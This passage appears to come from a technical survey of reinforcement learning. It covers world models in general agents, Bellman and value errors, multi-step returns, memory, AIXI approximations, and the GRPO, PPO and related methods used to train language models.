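Kim and Lee conclude that asymptotic optimality doesn't require an explicit world model. An agent could still have an implicit one. The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the term's meanings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use it for an approximation of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. They prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent can recover such an approximation from its choices.

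The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the state fully, the state is Markov, and every state is reachable from every other. Instead of a reward, the agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent follows a deterministic policy, and for every goal up to depth $n$ its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

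We can recover a probability by offering the agent a bet. Suppose we want to know how likely a robot's battery is to stay high after a search. The robot can meet its goal in two ways over the next 20 searches from a high battery. It can start with action $x$ and have the battery stay high at most $k$ times, or start with action $y$ and have it stay high more than $k$ times. Its first action reveals which side of the bet it takes. If the true probability is 0.9, the battery has a 32% chance of staying high at most 17 times and a 61% chance of staying high at most 18 times. An optimal agent therefore switches from $y$ to $x$ between $k = 17$ and $k = 18$, which gives an estimate of about $18/20$. Repeating this for every transition yields the whole model.

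For a transition with probability $p$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 100, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value. The bound shrinks as goals get deeper, even for agents that fail often. For rare transitions, the bound can be large relative to the probability itself, so an agent needn't know those transitions well.

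Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents performed well on average but failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The requirement of many goals is essential. The can-collecting robot's best policy is to search when its charge is high and recharge when it is low, whether $\alpha$ is 0.5 or 0.9, so its choices under that one reward don't reveal the condition of its battery. The long horizon matters too. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns only the next step, even an optimal agent's policy gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. AIQI is not a counterexample to their theorem, because it pursues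 a single reward in environments that need not have a finite, observable Markov state.

They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The theorem supports this conclusion if it means that a general agent's policy must contain the information in a model. As they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. It also doesn't show that building an explicit model is the easier way to acquire the information. A model-free learning method could still produce such an agent.

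*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose a side of every bet by coin toss and still meet the requirement, so its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough to recover the model from a deterministic agent.

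The theorem also holds when the agent doesn't observe the state, even if all states look the same, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. After its first action, the agent can move at random and still win its bet as often as any agent could, since there is no time limit. Only the choice of side requires knowledge of the hidden probabilities. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and Cifuentes leaves open which transitions its behaviour would then reveal.

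## Experiments: Bellman errors, memory and approximations of Bayesian agents

In practice, agents rarely solve their Bellman equations exactly, most states omit some relevant information, and no computer can run a universal mixture. Small experiments can show how much these shortcomings matter, because the experimenter often knows the true values or the best policy and can compare the agent with them. One clear failure in a small task shows that a condition doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not how common such failures are in larger tasks. Success in a small task might not carry over to larger ones either.

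### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

The Bellman error of a value estimate is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and an agent can estimate this difference from its own experience. The value error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. It matters more, but measuring it requires knowing the true values, so the Bellman error is an appealing substitute. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) tested this substitute on estimates of a fixed policy's values.

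Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the value error for action $a$ in state $s$. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so they drop out, and the Bellman error is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

If the estimates for successive steps are wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, most of the error cancels in the Bellman error. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and every estimate is too high by 100. The Bellman error is 1 everywhere. If instead every estimate is wrong by 1, with a random sign, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1. For this $\gamma$, when the size of the Bellman error averages 1 over the situations the policy visits, the average size of the value error can be between about 0.5 and 100.

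Fujimoto and colleagues then trained neural networks to estimate the values of expert policies in five simulated robot tasks. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to make the Bellman error small. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the right-hand side fixed as a target, moves the left-hand side towards it, and periodically updates the target. They compared both with a Monte Carlo method, which fits the estimates to observed returns.

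With a million transitions from the expert policy itself, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error of the three but typically the highest value error. The contrast became much larger when a noisier version of the policy collected the data. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
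|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

From the top row to the bottom, the Bellman error of residual minimisation falls by a factor of about 16 while its value error rises tenfold. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on all 25 noisy datasets across the five tasks.

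Missing data explain much of this difference. If the dataset doesn't contain the action the expert would take next, residual minimisation can reduce its Bellman error by changing its estimate for that action, whether or not the change is right. Fitted Q-evaluation can't do this because its target is fixed during the update, but it still depends on reasonable estimates for the missing actions. Fujimoto and colleagues show that an update reduces the largest error on the dataset if that error is larger than the discounted largest error in the targets. The network therefore has to generalise well while it is still learning.

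The Bellman error does correlate strongly with the value error when the data come from the policy itself and the same algorithm trained all the networks. The tasks were deterministic so that the Bellman error could be calculated exactly, and Fujimoto and colleagues expect residual minimisation to do worse in stochastic environments.

These results are another reason to define Bellman consistency by where an agent's updates lead rather than by how closely its current values satisfy the Bellman equation. A test for a small Bellman error would reject fitted Q-evaluation here and accept residual minimisation, even though fitted Q-evaluation has the better values.

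### Errors that add up over a long horizon

Even a good update rule can accumulate small errors. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. The lock has a row of states, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discount.

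Suppose every estimate is 0.01 above its target. Since the target contains the estimate for the next state, the error grows by 0.01 with each step away from the end and reaches 5.12 at a distance of 512 steps. An agent that adds up 64 actual rewards before it relies on an estimate uses only eight estimates over the same distance, so its error is 0.08, even though each of its estimates is also 0.01 above its target.

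Park and colleagues compared one-step and 64-step deep Q-learners on locks with between 256 and 4,096 states, using data that covered all states and actions evenly. The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Its temporal-difference errors were similar to the 64-step learner's, but its estimates were much further from the true values, especially in states far from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates gave little or no improvement.

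They also ran offline tests on four harder simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The datasets contained up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual number. The agents received compact descriptions of the physical state rather than camera images, and the data covered the relevant behaviour well, so missing information is unlikely to explain any failure.

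None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and none had any success with the eight cubes. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters, which took eight days of training, was not enough either. Using multi-step returns in the same method, without changing its networks, substantially improved results on many tasks.

Error accumulation is only part of the explanation, because a method that just imitated the data also failed with the eight cubes. Imitation did better when one network chose an intermediate goal and another chose the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines such goals with value estimates that look several steps ahead at a time. It was the only approach with meaningful success on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

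However, a 64-step return, like AIQI's returns, can make a good first action look bad if mistakes followed it in the data. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from segments of fixed length can make a good and a bad policy indistinguishable, even in a simple deterministic MDP with unlimited data. For example, an objective that counts only the next ten rewards gives the same value to two actions whose consequences first differ at step eleven. SHARSA avoids this particular problem by adding an estimate of what follows the segment.

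### Combining parts of different trajectories

Bellman updates have a traditional advantage, called stitching, that might justify these difficulties. Suppose one recorded trajectory goes from A through B to a dead end, and another goes from C through B to a reward. No recorded trajectory leads from A to the reward. A Q-learner learns from the second trajectory that B is valuable, and from the first how to reach B from A.

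Some sequence models don't use Bellman updates. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the Decision Transformer treats a trajectory as a sequence and learns to predict each action given the return that followed. To use it, one sets a high target return, lets the model act, and reduces the target by each reward received. A simpler version replaces the transformer with a small network whose only inputs are the current state and the target return.

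In the example, such a model's training data has no trajectory from A that earned the reward, so the model may not choose the right actions when given that reward as a target. It can also favor an action whose high returns came from luck. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.6, while another gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Every recorded return of 1 followed the second action, so a model given a target of 1 will choose that action, even though its average reward is 0.1.

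*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) proposes a method that learns the best return the data support and uses it as the target, without any Bellman updates. In the example, the agent could follow the recorded action from A to B and then, at B, ask for the reward. The paper proves that this improves on ordinary return-conditioned learning, and the method outperformed the Decision Transformer in its experiments. But requesting the best return recorded from each state doesn't always produce the best combination of recorded actions. If another action at A had given an immediate reward of 0.2, the best recorded return from A would be 0.2, and the agent would take that action and miss the larger reward available from B.

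*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared temporal-difference methods, which use Bellman updates, with Monte Carlo methods. The agents carried boxes to target positions on a small grid, and each collected 500 million transitions during training.

One test used a 6×6 grid divided into four quarters. During training, the agents had to move boxes from one quarter to a neighbouring one. At test time, they had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which takes two of the moves learned in training, one after the other. With one box, the temporal-difference agent succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo agents did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference agent's success rate fell to zero.

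The failures often began when the agent carried one box towards the final quarter too early. This left the boxes in an arrangement that had never occurred in training. One box has 36 possible positions on this grid, but four identical boxes have 58,905 possible arrangements, so training is much less likely to cover the ones the agent encounters at test time.

Another test used three boxes on a 5×5 grid. In training one box was already in place, while at test time the agent had to move all three. The test required the agent to handle new combinations of a familiar arrangement and a goal. Two of the three Monte Carlo agents did nearly as well as in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute the third one's poor performance mostly to poor exploration. A much larger value network helped both kinds of method, and network size mattered more than whether the agent used Bellman updates.

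In these tests, Bellman updates were neither necessary nor sufficient for stitching. They gave a clear advantage in the one-box case, where the two familiar moves share an intermediate arrangement. The tests were deterministic and gave agents a lot of experience for the size of the grid, so they don't show that Monte Carlo methods can do as well with limited data or random outcomes.

### What memory adds

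*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) includes a maze simple enough that we can calculate the benefit of memory exactly. It has four cells in a row, and the third from the left contains a reward of 1. The agent starts in one of the other three cells at random, can move left or right, and sees the same thing in every cell. We assume that after each success it starts again in a random cell.

| Agent | Average reward per step |
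|---|---|
| Always moves right, or always moves left | 0 |
| No memory, moves right at random about 72% of the time | 0.34 |
| Remembers its moves since the last success and goes right, right, left | 0.50 |

An agent that always moves right eventually starts in the last cell and stays there forever. Random moves prevent this but waste steps. The agent with memory needs at most three steps, because two moves right without a reward show that it is in the last cell.

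Memory can also make it worthwhile to gather information. In the tiger problem from the same paper, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent's reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which gives the correct location 85% of the time. An agent that opens a door immediately gets −45 on average. One that listens until the reports for one door outnumber those for the other by two gets about 4 on average, but it has to remember the reports.

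In *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) built a larger task of this kind. An agent on a 7×7 grid has to rescue four victims and avoid eight hazards, and it can listen for clues about which is which. They trained their agent, BEN, in related simulations and then gave it a single attempt in a new environment, where it rescued all the victims and avoided all the hazards. A version whose values depended only on the current state and action repeatedly ran into hazards.

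A recurrent network does not solve the problem by itself, because storing the reports is useful only if the agent also learns to collect them. In another comparison, where agents began with no knowledge of the task, Fellows and colleagues tested PPO with a recurrent network. It had access to the history but earned less reward than both BEN and BootDQN+Prior, a Bayesian method that explored better but never learned to listen.

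Fellows and colleagues explain the failure of the Bayesian method with a theorem that methods of its type can learn only mixtures of the policies that would be best if the agent knew which environment it was in. Such an agent would never need to listen, so none of these mixtures includes listening. For the same reason, none includes looking through the windows in the zoo example.

### Bayesian behaviour without Bayes' rule

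An agent with memory can learn to act like a Bayesian one without explicit hypotheses. Suppose we train a recurrent network on many slot machines, drawing each machine's probabilities from a fixed distribution. The average return over these machines is the expected return in a mixture environment with that distribution as its prior, so the policy that maximises it is Bayes-optimal. In the earlier example with two pulls, a fully trained network would try the unknown arm first and switch if it did not pay.

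Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether meta-training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour in practice. They used ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks were small, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for the slot machines. After training, they behaved almost identically to Bayes-optimal agents.

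The networks' weights stayed fixed during a test episode, so all the learning about a particular machine took place in memory. Researchers often call this in-context learning.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the two kinds of agent. For a biased coin, a Bayesian agent needs to store only how many heads and tails it has seen. The researchers looked for a way to map the network's internal states to such summaries while preserving the agent's outputs. This generally worked well, but mapping in the opposite direction was less accurate. The network probably distinguishes histories that a Bayesian agent would treat as equivalent, such as heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads.

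The internal evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence because, in the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had states that were easy to map to those of the Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own internal state, which would preserve the necessary information without any useful calculation.

These tasks had to be small because exact Bayesian solutions are rarely available for larger ones. Bayes-optimal behaviour also requires that training converge to the best policy and that the network be able to represent it. Networks with too little memory could not perform optimally. Even perfect training would give Bayes-optimal behaviour only for the distribution of training tasks, which serves as an implicit prior. If that distribution contained no machines of a certain kind, we would have no reason to expect good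 behaviour on them.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and obtained agents that responded to risk and to their own lack of knowledge in ways a Bayes-optimal agent does not. So memory and varied tasks don't lead to Bayes-optimality unless the training also rewards expected return.

### Running an approximation of AIXI

MC-AIXI-CTW changes AIXI substantially so that a computer can run it. Its models use only a limited stretch of recent history, between 32 and 96 bits in the nine test tasks. This brings back a form of the Markov assumption, since an environment that depends on anything older is outside the model class.

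With context tree weighting, the remaining Bayesian calculation requires little computation. The time to process a percept depends on the context's length and the percept's size, but not on how long the agent has been running. Planning requires more computation. Before each action during learning, the agent simulated 500 possible futures, each 2 to 12 steps long.

Such short simulations also weaken AIXI's built-in reason to explore, because information has no value to the planner if it only helps after the last simulated step. The agent therefore also took some actions at random. In the cheese maze, where a simulated mouse looks for food, the settings imply that about 37% of its actions were still random after 10,000 steps.

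The tasks ranged from the four-cell maze to a version of Pacman on a 17×17 grid with 65,536 possible observations. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two general learners, Active-LZ and U-tree, the algorithm that splits states with statistical tests. The experimenters first let each agent explore and then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without exploration. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or outperformed both competitors wherever they were compared. It ran on a machine with eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

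### When the planner matters more than the theorem

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared several universal agents in the AIXIjs software. The main task was a 10×10 maze with a hidden dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent there. Ordinary steps gave a reward of −1 and hitting a wall gave −10. The agent could see only whether each neighbouring cell was a wall. Each result was an average over 50 runs.

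In one version, the agent knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was, and it held one hypothesis for each of the 100 cells. In another, it was also uncertain about the walls and the number of dispensers. The approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent earned significantly more in the second version, where it explored more because it had more left to learn. This is surprising because correct information is supposed to help a Bayes-optimal agent. Limited planning is a likely reason for the result.

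The agents planned only six steps ahead, although the discount factor was 0.99. Those six steps carry only about 6% of the total discount weight, and it takes 459 steps to reach 99%. Even so, planning with 100 hypotheses, five actions and 600 simulated futures could require on the order of 1.8 million calculations per action in the worst case. Listing every possible maze instead would be infeasible, because even a 6×6 grid in which each cell is either empty or a wall has about 70 billion versions.

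Thompson sampling performed worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, the opposite of their order in the theorems on asymptotic optimality. A Thompson sampler picks one possible location for the dispenser, goes there and waits for a whole planning period, although one or two steps would usually be enough to test the guess. If the location is more than six steps away, the planner finds no route to a reward, and the agent does nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, because planning with a single hypothesis takes less computation.

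The theorem concerns unlimited time and exact planning, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. But the experiment shows that the theorem is a poor guide to which agent will do better under the experiment's limits.

The prior also had a large effect. Aslanides and colleagues tested an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. All their hypotheses were equally complex, so they ranked them by the position of each hypothesis's cell in a list that began near the agent's starting point. In deterministic mazes, this agent did significantly better than a Bayesian agent that weighted all cells equally. Its advantage came from a ranking that suited the maze. If the dispenser had been at the far end, a different ranking would presumably have worked better.

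### Hypotheses about updates, and hypotheses that arrive later

BEN also reduces computation by holding hypotheses only about the target of a Bellman update, which is a single number (the reward plus the discounted value of the next history). Most Bayesian agents hold hypotheses about the next state, which may consist of many numbers. Fellows and colleagues illustrate the possible reduction with a standard statistical example, in which estimating a bell-shaped distribution to a given accuracy takes 19 samples in two dimensions but 842,000 in ten.

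They prove that an agent can be Bayes-optimal with hypotheses of this kind. BEN is therefore both a hypothesis-based agent and a value learner, and unlike AIQI it uses the Bellman equation directly. The guarantee requires fully solving the optimisation problem after every new observation. This is not feasible, so BEN takes a few steps towards the solution each time. It performed well on the 7×7 grid, but that does not show how close the approximation would remain in a much larger task.

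Other successors to MC-AIXI-CTW try to widen the class of hypotheses. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) lets the agent use logical features of the whole history instead of only its most recent part, and tests the agent on controlling epidemics. With $D$ yes-or-no features, its data structure averages over $2^{2^D}$ models (more than four billion when $D = 5$) in time proportional to $D$.

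That agent's features are fixed once learning starts, so more data cannot correct a bad selection. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) lets a person add new models while the agent is running. Ordinary Bayesian updating could not give these models any weight, because they would have started with zero.

The DynamicHedgeAIXI agent gives a new model the weight it would have if it had predicted past rewards exactly as well as the agent's mixture. Suppose the mixture gave the rewards received so far a total probability of one in a million, and an old model gave them one in a billion. In the simplest version of the rule, a new model with the same prior weight would start with a thousand times the old model's current weight.

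The agent has a guarantee relative to the best sequence of models available to it, so the true environment doesn't need to be in its model class from the beginning. Yang-Zhao and colleagues also tested it on controlling epidemics in large contact networks, where it adapted quickly to useful new models. Someone has to supply those models, whereas AIXI's class includes every computable hypothesis from the start.

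## Current practice: reinforcement learning of language models

Much of what people called reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 was training language models. A model already trained on a large body of text answers questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The published methods show how well the two textbook conditions, Bellman consistency and the Markov assumption, fit current practice.

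### Text generation as a Markov decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual formulation, the state is the question followed by the model's text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. On mathematics problems, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with no discount and no reward before the end.

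The state is the whole history, so the Markov property holds by construction. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, note that this state grows with every token. The transitions are also deterministic, and the possible texts form a tree in which each text has exactly one predecessor.

Answers have a maximum length, so we can solve the Bellman equation backwards from the finished texts, and it has one solution even without a discount. The optimal value of a partial answer is 1 if some continuation leads to a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for almost any partial answer with enough room left, even one full of mistakes, because the model could still correct itself. The value under the current policy is more useful, since it is the probability that this model will finish correctly.

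In this kind of MDP, an agent can act optimally using the values of a very bad policy. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that picks every token at random. Its value for a partial answer is positive exactly when a correct continuation exists, so an agent that always chooses the token with the highest value avoids dead ends whenever it can. The proof requires that rewards take only two values. Suppose every continuation of one token earned 0.5, while a quarter of the continuations of another earned 1 and the rest earned 0. The agent would choose the first token, because its average reward is 0.5 rather than 0.25, and miss the reward of 1.

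Random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so nobody could estimate these values by sampling it. The algorithm of He and colleagues instead represents the values with the language model's own parameters and samples high-value tokens more often. On three sets of competition problems, it raised average accuracy by 8.2 points over existing methods.

### Tools and partial views

When a model uses tools, the environment adds text too, such as a web page or an error message. The model can't predict this text with certainty, so the transitions are no longer deterministic from its point of view.

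*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes such tasks as POMDPs. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model gets a page, types a search or clicks a button, and gets another page. If its input includes every page and action so far, that input is still a Markov state. But in *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, the model's input is only the part of the state that is visible or necessary for its decision. If the software drops old pages to save space, and one of them gave the delivery cost of an item, the model is like the agent in the corridor that has forgotten the sign.

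*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes training language model agents from earlier work on language models by contrasting MDPs with POMDPs. Developers now train agents on a large scale. *GLM-5* (2026), a language model report, mentions more than 10,000 software engineering environments.

### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular after DeepSeek used it for its R1 model, does not use a learned value function. A round of training has six steps.

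1. Give the model a question and let it write several answers, for example four.
2. Score the answers. Suppose the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so the results, called advantages, are +1, −1, −1 and +1.
4. Give every token in an answer that answer's advantage, divided by the number of tokens in the answer.
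5. Change the model's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can push a token's probability.
6. Discard the answers and continue with new questions.

If the scores were 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer would have an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success would have more influence. If all four scores were the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

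The mean score of a GRPO group estimates one value, that of the bare question under the current policy. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. But GRPO doesn't store this estimate or relate it to the value of any later state, so the Bellman constraint doesn't apply to it. Like REINFORCE, GRPO is a policy-gradient method and therefore a counterexample to de los Riscos and colleagues' definition.

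*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons in a language model that predict values, on the intuition that a capable policy may encode information about them. Even if it does, no step of GRPO checks whether the encoded values are consistent with one another.

### Methods with a learned value function

PPO, the main alternative, trains a critic to estimate the value of each partial answer. With no discount, the temporal-difference error of a step is its reward plus the change in estimated value. Suppose the critic assigns a question a value of 0.5. The model finds a promising approach, which raises the value to 0.9, then makes an arithmetic mistake, which lowers it to 0.2, and then gives a wrong answer. The temporal-difference errors are +0.4, −0.7 and −0.2, so the arithmetic mistake receives the largest penalty. GRPO would give the promising approach and the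 mistake the same negative advantage.

PPO's advantage for a step is a weighted sum of the errors from that step onwards, with weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is just that step's error. At $\lambda = 1$, the later values cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the value before the step, which gives advantages of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.2. A lower $\lambda$ means more bootstrapping, or reliance on the critic's later estimates.

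This helps only if the critic is accurate. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics distinguish between answers but fail to track how value changes within one answer, which is the information GRPO lacks.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) studied why critics fail. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so that a failure would point to the training method. When the critic's targets included its own earlier predictions, it soon matched those targets almost perfectly, but training remained unstable. Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments also showed that close agreement with a Bellman target doesn't make values accurate.

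Training the critic on the final score instead made learning more stable, as did restricting its predictions to the range of possible scores. This critic learns by the Monte Carlo method, without Bellman updates. In larger tests, the resulting method used one answer per question and matched or beat a group-based method that used 16, with the same total number of answers.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The better method depended on the batch size, the number of answers or attempts in each update. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 or more. On longer command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied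 at 2,048. Wei and colleagues ran each command-line setting only once.

They attribute the pattern to noise and bias. A critic makes each update less noisy, but its errors can bias updates in the wrong direction. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias. In the simulated control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of lightly bootstrapped PPO on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the critic's benefit in those tasks came from having a value estimate at all, and hardly any from linking estimates at successive steps.

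Critics are also used to train large models. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method used in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, which is inefficient when some attempts take much longer than others. SAO uses a critic and makes only one attempt per task. When a tool returns text, SAO skips that text and compares the critic's value estimate at the end of the model's command with its estimate at the start of the model's next one.

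In tests with a smaller model, SAO solved 29.8% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, while GRPO with the same clipping rule solved 27.0%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, SAO scored 97.3% and GRPO scored 93.5%. But the critic's preparation matters. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without SAO's pretrained critic and found that GRPO did better on single-answer reasoning, while the critic-based method still did better on tasks with several rounds of actions.

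### Putting a Bellman equation back

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, restore an explicit Bellman constraint without a separate critic. Their method, TBRM, treats the numbers that a language model computes for each possible next token, its logits, as action values. The agent maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. TBRM adds up the Bellman errors of all the tokens in an answer and squares the total. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $R$, most terms cancel, leaving

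$$\Big(V_\theta(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{R}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is right half the time. The total is zero for every answer when the trained model is 1.46 times as likely as the reference model to give each correct answer and 0.54 times as likely to give each wrong one. The trained model is then right 73% of the time, and its policy is the best one for the penalised objective.

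The values of partial answers don't appear in the formula. Adding the same number to all the logits at an intermediate point changes neither the policy nor the total, but the Bellman equation for individual tokens no longer holds. TBRM therefore enforces consistency over whole answers, which is enough to determine the right policy. On six mathematics benchmarks, it scored an average of 1.3 points higher than GRPO. It also did better than PPO and took 22.5% less time to train.

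The method relies on deterministic transitions. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) explains that minimising squared Bellman errors ordinarily requires two independent samples of the next state after the same action. When the transition only appends a token, only one next state is possible, so a second sample would add nothing. A tool with unpredictable output makes the second sample necessary again. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that value terms in a closely related formula no longer cancel when transitions are random.

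### Is it reinforcement learning in name only?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is close to supervised learning because of two assumptions, that a state is just the sequence of tokens so far and that every token in an answer shares equally in the final reward. Together, these assumptions reduce the problem to a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation (here, the question), takes one action (the whole answer) and receives a reward.

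The derivation starts from GRPO's objective, leaves out the penalty for departing from a reference model, and assumes that no token reaches the clipping limit. All tokens in an answer have the same advantage, so the objective splits into a part that makes correct answers more likely and a part that makes wrong ones less likely. This simplified objective resembles filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model writes answers, a checker selects the correct ones, and the model trains on those. In the group with scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, the only remaining difference is that GRPO also trains against the two wrong answers.

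They tested versions of this simpler method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
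| Correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Training on correct answers only, the usual meaning of filtered fine-tuning, scored 18 points below GRPO on Countdown with the larger model. Training on both correct and incorrect answers comes closer to GRPO, but it differs from ordinary supervised learning because the model produces its own answers, receives a score, and becomes less likely to repeat the ones that failed. With one update per batch of answers, this is REINFORCE with a reward of +1 or −1. Training on correct answers only is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0, since a reward of zero cancels the update. Samineni and colleagues found a real similarity, but it equally supports calling filtered fine-tuning on a model's own answers a simple form of reinforcement learning.

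The comparison with a bandit describes GRPO well because GRPO splits credit equally among tokens. That split is a choice made in the algorithm and doesn't follow from the definition of the state, since PPO uses the same states and gives different tokens different advantages. Samineni and colleagues found that PPO did no better than GRPO on GSM8K, so finer credit made little difference there, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that it can help on longer tasks with small batches. For agents that use tools, the state also contains text from the environment, not just the model's own actions.

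Samineni and colleagues also offer an explanation for why answers get longer during training. GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so a total penalty of 1 becomes 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.0025 for one of 400. In their experiments, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO but not when the model trained on correct answers alone. The division by length causes this growth, and a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division without changing the MDP, so the bias is a weak argument against the MDP formulation as a whole.

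### Giving the model a shorter state

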